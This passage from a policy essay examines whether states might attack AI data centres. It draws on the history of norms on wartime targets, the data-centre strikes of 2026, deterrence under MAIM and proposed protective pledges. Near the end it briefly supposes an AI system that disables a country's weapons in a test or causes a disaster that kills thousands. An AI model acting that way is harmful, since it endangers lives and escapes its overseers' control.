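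Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on who can act first. A defender can use AI to find and fix flaws in its software before release, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed or been slow to fix. Old equipment in a power station may stay vulnerable for years, while a wealthy AI company can replace its software quickly. AI might therefore make it easier to attack the services a data centre relies on, even as the training system itself becomes harder to break into.

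Unlike the operator of a power grid, the leading developer could also use its newest model for its own defence before anyone else had access to it. Its defences might therefore improve as it approached superintelligence. The threat of cyber sabotage could then weaken as rivals became surer of the danger and more eager to attack.

AI could also remove some of the delays that have helped to keep cyber conflicts small. Borghard and Lonergan argue that the time attackers need to find new ways into a target's systems gives leaders a chance to talk and reconsider. If AI cut that preparation from months to days, two governments could exchange several attacks before investigators identified who launched the first. AI might speed up the investigation too, but leaders would still need time to decide whether to believe its findings.

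## How quickly norms about targets change

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the world regarded firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that such attitudes change. By October 2026, both sides in two wars had bombed data centres. A peacetime strike would still be a much bigger step. The history of other forbidden targets and weapons suggests how fast restraint can fail and why it sometimes lasts.

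### How norms form and decay

The best-known account of how norms spread comes from the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. If enough do, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades", as other governments adopt it to look legitimate or avoid standing out. Eventually people take the norm for granted and hardly discuss breaking it.

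Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for adoption of a norm at about a third of all states. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied the opposite process in *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012). Decay begins when a state breaks a norm and the others don't punish it. Other governments then learn that they can break it with little penalty, or feel that keeping to it puts them at a disadvantage, and violations spread as compliance once did.

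Before 2026, no campaign had persuaded governments to spare data centres specifically. The law protected them like any other civilian building, and armed forces had rarely seen a reason to attack them. So some of the earlier restraint probably came from a lack of interest, which can end as soon as a commander finds a use for an attack.

### Three forbidden ways of fighting

Between the world wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas as inhumane. Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid all three when they went to war in 1939. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, asks why restraint soon collapsed for submarine attacks and bombing but held for gas.

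**Submarines.** A 1930 treaty banned submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first getting the people on board to safety. Britain and Germany reaffirmed the rule in 1936. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Hitler had ordered restraint and at first did not believe a German submarine was responsible. Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the rules. German submarine officers then used those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks.

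No treaty covered the bombing of cities, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the Second World War to spare undefended ones, an agreement that lasted nine months. On the night of 11 May 1940, British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without approval from London, and the British government authorised a bombing campaign four days later. Germany did not retaliate. On 24 August, 12 German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day.

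Both countries prepared for gas warfare, but neither used gas against the other on the battlefield. Japan did use gas in China, though, and Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers.

| Restraint between Britain and Germany | First serious breach | What followed | How long it took to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning** | 3 September 1939 | Germany had largely abandoned the rule against British ships by October, and Britain abandoned it in spring 1940 | About a month for Germany |
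| **No bombing of cities** | 11 May 1940 | Raids on London and Berlin in late August | About three and a half months |
| **No gas on the battlefield** | None | The restraint held until Germany's defeat in May 1945 | It did not collapse |

### Why some accidents led to escalation

Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He argues that a service tends to treat an incident as a reason to escalate if it prefers the kind of warfare that escalation would bring, and is more likely to dismiss the same incident as an accident if it dislikes that kind of warfare.

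German submarine crews had trained to attack trade aggressively and received instructions on following the rules only on the eve of war. The British navy favoured battleships and saw little value in submarine attacks on merchant ships. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, although it could have torpedoed the ship while submerged. The *Bremen* was in fact serving as a troopship, so an attack would have been lawful.

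The preferences were reversed in the air war. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force mainly supported the army. Germany ignored the first British raids, but Britain treated a mistaken German raid as a reason to bomb Berlin.

Legro also considers whether the confusion of battle explains the outcomes. Confusion doesn't explain the attack on the *Athenia* well, because the evening was clear and the submarine's crew was close enough to see that the ship had no guns. Fear of being attacked first doesn't explain it either, since the *Athenia* posed no threat to the submarine.

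Three cases are too few to separate the effect of culture from the effect of political leaders' wishes. Winston Churchill had asked in July 1940 about preparing to bomb Berlin by 1 September, so he may have wanted an excuse to do it. Hitler still hoped for peace with Britain, which gave him a reason to overlook the early raids whatever his air force preferred.

### Restraints that lasted or recovered

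Fear of retaliation is one reason no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue in *The Culture of National Security* (1996) that deterrence alone does not explain the non-use of nuclear or chemical weapons. States have also held back from using them against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. The United States, for example, did not use gas against Japanese soldiers, although Japan posed no threat of retaliating with it.

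The norm against nuclear weapons also has an unusually clear boundary. Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion in a city for anything else, and a government that caused one could hardly call it a minor exception. An attack on a data centre looks much like an attack on a warehouse or an office. The difference between peace and war among nuclear powers is much clearer than the difference between these targets, so restraint on striking data centres in peacetime may last longer than restraint on striking them during a war.

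Norms can also recover. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* (2004) compares air warfare in 1939–1945 with air warfare in 1990–2004. Early in the Second World War, American bomber crews joked that they could hit any city, as long as it was big enough. By 2004 a crew could aim at one window of a building. Precision weapons made it much easier to spare civilians, so obeying the norm no longer meant giving up most of the military benefit of bombing.

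Precision is less reassuring for data centres. A drone that can find one building can attack a data centre without burning down the surrounding district. A government can then claim to be fighting carefully, even though losing that building may disrupt hospitals and banks hundreds of kilometres away.

### How data centres compare

The wartime cases suggest that restraint fails faster when the first breach goes unpunished, when victims retaliate in kind, and when armed forces see military value in the forbidden attack. Vague rules may also speed its failure. On these measures, the restraint on attacking data centres in war was already weak by October 2026.

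No government is publicly known to have imposed a separate penalty on Iran for hitting Amazon's data centres. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and had themselves attacked data centres there. About a month after the Amazon strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute.

Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia predicted in their March commentary for the Royal United Services Institute that "where Iran has stepped, others will likely follow". Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres that autumn, but Russia had little need for Iran's example because it had already hit Ukrainian government data centres in 2022.

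**Retaliation.** Ukraine attacked Yandex about three weeks after Russia intensified its campaign against Ukrainian data centres. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, explains why Ukraine may have had less to lose from this exchange. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, whereas Russia's policies and Western sanctions kept Russian systems in Russia. Airport websites and glucose monitors were among the services that failed after the Yandex strikes.

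A norm that depends on reciprocity is weaker when one side would suffer much less from its collapse. The United States has far more computing capacity in large data centres than China does, so it should have more interest than China in protecting a norm against attacking them. Data centres in Tehran were still bombed, perhaps because Iran had little ability to strike those in the United States.

Armed forces increasingly depend on commercial computing. Jarnecki and Sylvia note that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud, and that Amazon hosts Maven, an American system for analysing intelligence. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) reports a retired general's warning that a shortage of computing power would be "catastrophic". Generals who repeat such warnings about their own data centres give an enemy more reason to attack them.

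Legro's cases give mixed evidence on whether vague rules fail sooner than precise ones. The treaty rule on submarines was fairly precise but failed within weeks, while the looser understanding on bombing lasted for months. For data centres, the legal test is reasonably clear but the facts are hard to establish. Cloud companies keep secret which buildings serve which customers, so an attacker can claim that a building served the enemy's army, and outsiders can seldom check. Buzatu expects the law to "erode in practice" through such uncertainty rather than fail all at once.

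Military culture probably weakens restraint too. The Chinese armed forces plan to win by paralysing the enemy's whole system of operations, including its information networks, according to a 2018 RAND study by Jeffrey Engstrom. If Legro's theory is right, a force with such plans would be quick to treat an accidental hit on a Chinese data centre as permission to attack American ones.

Doug Madory, an internet analyst whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, expects people to remember 2026 as the year drone attacks on data centres became commonplace. That fairly describes practice in these wars, but it doesn't show whether the attacks also became acceptable.

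### Accepted targets, or repeated violations

Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies, thinks attacks on data centres have become acceptable to the states that carry them out. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (October 2026), he argued that Ukraine's strikes on Yandex almost certainly show what governments will consider "an effective and legitimate strategic target from now on". He also expects such attacks "in conflicts short of war", as governments learn how important data centres are.

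O'Brien's reasoning starts from the effectiveness of attacks on data centres. He thinks they can weaken information warfare, which he believes has become more important than tanks. The disputed drop in Russian bot activity is weak evidence for this. The disruption to Russian businesses and public services is better evidence that such attacks work, but it is also why many lawyers object to them.

Lawyers who specialise in armed conflict would add that even frequent violations do not abolish a rule. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that if a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception or justification that the rule allows, its defence tends to confirm the rule.

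The attackers of 2026 mostly behaved this way. Russia named a military purpose for each of its targets, Ukraine said it wanted to disrupt military planning, and Iran claimed to be investigating military use. None announced that civilian data centres had lost their protection. Milanovic and Schmitt could therefore examine both the Russian and Ukrainian justifications under existing law.

Such statements help preserve the law but may do little for the people who depend on the data centres. A Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* compares the attacks to bombing a power station that supplies both soldiers and civilians.

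A rule can stay in force for years while a state breaks it, as attacks on power stations show. Russia has bombed Ukraine's electricity system repeatedly since October 2022. It continued after the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over those attacks in March 2024.

The strikes of 2026 seem to have had a similar effect. They made attacks on data centres an expected part of a major war, but did not make it lawful to attack civilian ones. Governments and companies now have to plan for more attacks, whatever the courts eventually decide about the 2026 strikes.

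### From wartime strikes to a peacetime attack

Defense.info, a defence website, argues that if America's adversaries attack data centres abroad, they have no reason to stop at the American coast. It points to Northern Virginia, where three counties have more than 300 data centres a short drive from the Pentagon.

There are strong reasons to stop there. Iran hit data centres in neighbouring countries that hosted American forces, after the United States began bombing it. A peacetime attack on data centres in Virginia would strike a nuclear power's own territory and start a war with it. Ukraine did attack data centres inside Russia, also a nuclear power, but it had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than four years.

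The United States bombed Iraq's power system in 1991, and NATO attacked Yugoslavia's in 1999. These attacks made power stations familiar wartime targets, but they did not lead the United States, Russia or China to bomb one another's grids in peacetime. Similarly, armies have bombed arms factories for more than a century without making it normal to bomb a rival's factories in peacetime.

The strikes of 2026 are weak evidence that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres in a peacetime crisis over AI. Suppose that, before the strikes, an analyst put the chance of this at 2%. Suppose the analyst also thought that data centres had a 90% chance of being bombed in wars like those of 2026 if either country was willing to bomb the other's in such a crisis, and a 70% chance if neither was. The second figure is high because states at war bomb most things that help the enemy. After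 the strikes, the analyst should raise the estimate from 2% to about 2.6%.

A missile strike by one state on another's data centre while the two were at peace would be much stronger evidence. If the analyst gave such a strike a 30% chance in the first case and a 3% chance in the second, seeing one would raise the 2% to about 17%. The figures are invented, but the difference between the two results doesn't depend on their exact values.

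O'Brien's prediction about conflicts short of war is more convincing for covert sabotage than for missiles. The suspected arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October would be an early example if Russia was behind it. States already tolerate a good deal of hacking, so a government could move from cyberattacks to small acts of physical sabotage in steps that each look only slightly worse than the last, without ever deciding to bomb anyone.

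The 2026 strikes could matter more if the United States and China went to war for another reason, such as Taiwan. The Intercept (2026) argues that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI may turn sites across the United States into legitimate military targets. Restraint can disappear quickly once a war has begun. The United States went to war in 1917 partly because Germany attacked merchant ships without warning, and it later accepted the treaty rules on submarines. But on 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

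### What could change governments' minds in peacetime

A government at peace would need an equally powerful reason to abandon restraint. It could have one if it believed that a rival's AI project threatened its survival, and some people in the industry describe the stakes in almost those terms.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that very powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer. He imagined it as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wrote that a competent security official would probably call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

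Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who had recently left Meta, disagreed. He told the Financial Times that same month that large language models, the kind of AI that Anthropic and its main competitors build, were a dead end when it came to superintelligence. If Beijing believed LeCun, it would have little reason to risk war over an American training run. Neither man was neutral, since Amodei was selling such models and LeCun was starting a company to develop an alternative.

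Officials in the US and China have instead concluded from the high stakes that they should build and use AI faster. In a January 2026 strategy for military AI, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its developers intend. China's five-year plan, adopted in March, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Neither document threatens a rival's data centres.

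No government appears to have said publicly that it would use force to stop a rival's AI project. Governments may have secret plans, but a secret plan cannot deter a rival as MAIM requires. The most visible joint step the United States and China took in 2026 was agreeing to talk about AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that today's attitudes are not a permanent barrier, and leaders' views could still change within weeks. An AI system that disabled a country's weapons in a test, or caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, would give leaders evidence that no essay can provide. A secret intelligence report might persuade a few officials before the public heard anything. However, a shock that made leaders more afraid of AI would not reduce their fear of nuclear war, so it might lead them to negotiate rather than attack.

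### Protecting some data centres

States could strengthen wartime restraint by giving special protection to registered data centres that keep hospitals, emergency calls or water systems running. Additional Protocol I already has a similar rule for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because attacking them could release water or radiation and kill many civilians.

To qualify for protection, a site would have to do no military work, and someone would have to verify this. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a "digital emblem" to identify the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations, as the red cross identifies ambulances. An emblem could not physically stop an attack, but it would make it harder for an attacker to claim that it didn't know what it was hitting. A frontier AI campus would rarely qualify, because its owner may also sell computing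 or AI models to the armed forces.

A data centre's protected status depends on separating military from civilian computing, which the law of armed conflict requires only where feasible. Buzatu recommends that armed forces strictly isolate their data and AI models if they can't leave shared commercial clouds. Leaving might make civilians safer but give an army worse tools.

Separation would also help neutral countries. UNIDIR points out that a country's armed forces may rely on data centres in states that are not at war, which could tempt an enemy to attack those centres and widen the conflict. According to Just Security, the Israeli armed forces reportedly stored intelligence on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. If an army kept its data on its own servers at home, an enemy would have less reason to bomb a third country.

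Governments might make progress on these questions without a treaty. Buzatu proposes a process like the one behind the Montreux Document of 2008, in which 17 states set out how existing law applied to private military companies. The document created no new legal duties, but it gave governments and companies a common reference. A version for military AI could specify who must separate the servers and who may inspect them.

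None of this would do much to prevent a peacetime attack on an AI project. A government that feared a rival's unfinished model would fear it just as much if the rival's army kept its own servers elsewhere.

### A pledge modelled on India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In the 1980s, Pakistan worried that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. The two governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

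The agreement has two main parts:

- Neither country may carry out, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, that aims to destroy or damage a nuclear facility in the other. This covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material.
- On 1 January each year, the two countries exchange lists with the latitude and longitude of their facilities. They must also report changes.

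India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities has no inspections, and analysts have long suspected that the lists of facilities the two governments exchange are incomplete. The governments have still exchanged them every year since 1992, including after their fighting in 1999 and May 2025. Neither is known to have attacked a listed facility. The agreement may not be the reason, because both countries would also fear radiation and nuclear retaliation. But maintaining it takes little effort, and it lets each government regularly confirm that it still accepts the restraint.

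The United States and China could make a similar pledge about AI data centres. They might list every site above 100 megawatts, which would reveal few secrets because satellites can already detect data centres of that size. The UN Charter already prohibits a peacetime missile strike, so the pledge would be most useful if it covered covert sabotage and cyberattacks that fall short of a use of force. The two countries would have to specify whether spoiling a training run counts as damage. The pledge could leave out espionage, as the South Asian agreement does.

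China would have less to gain from such a pledge because its known sites are much smaller, so it might ask for something in return, such as easier access to advanced chips. Both countries would also hesitate to protect sites that their enemy's armed forces use. The India–Pakistan agreement makes no exception for war, but a data centre used to guide missiles during a war over Taiwan would be a far more tempting target than a research reactor. The two governments could exclude military sites from the pledge, but they would then have to agree on which sites were military. If the pledge covered military sites too, each government would have a reason to move its military computing into the protected data centres.

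Mazarr favours a pledge of this kind, but it would remove the threat that MAIM depends on. In the earlier example, state A gave up its project only if it thought an attack was more than two thirds likely. If A puts the chance at 70% before the pledge, and a fairly believable promise cuts this to 35%, A goes ahead with the project. The pledge reduces the danger of a mistaken attack, but it also reduces the pressure on A to avoid a dangerous project.

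The opposite combination would be worse. If B signed the pledge while secretly preparing sabotage, A might relax its security and continue its project. An attack would then surprise A and give it less reason to believe any promise B made to end the crisis.

States could try to combine the two ideas by protecting only data centres that stay within agreed limits on AI. A site that exceeded the limits would lose the pledge's protection. The UN Charter would still protect it, so B might gain a legal route to cyber countermeasures but not to missiles. B would need inspections to know whether A had broken the limits, and A would want the same access to B's sites. The two governments would then have something close to the verified agreement that Hendrycks and Khoja hope will eventually replace MAIM.
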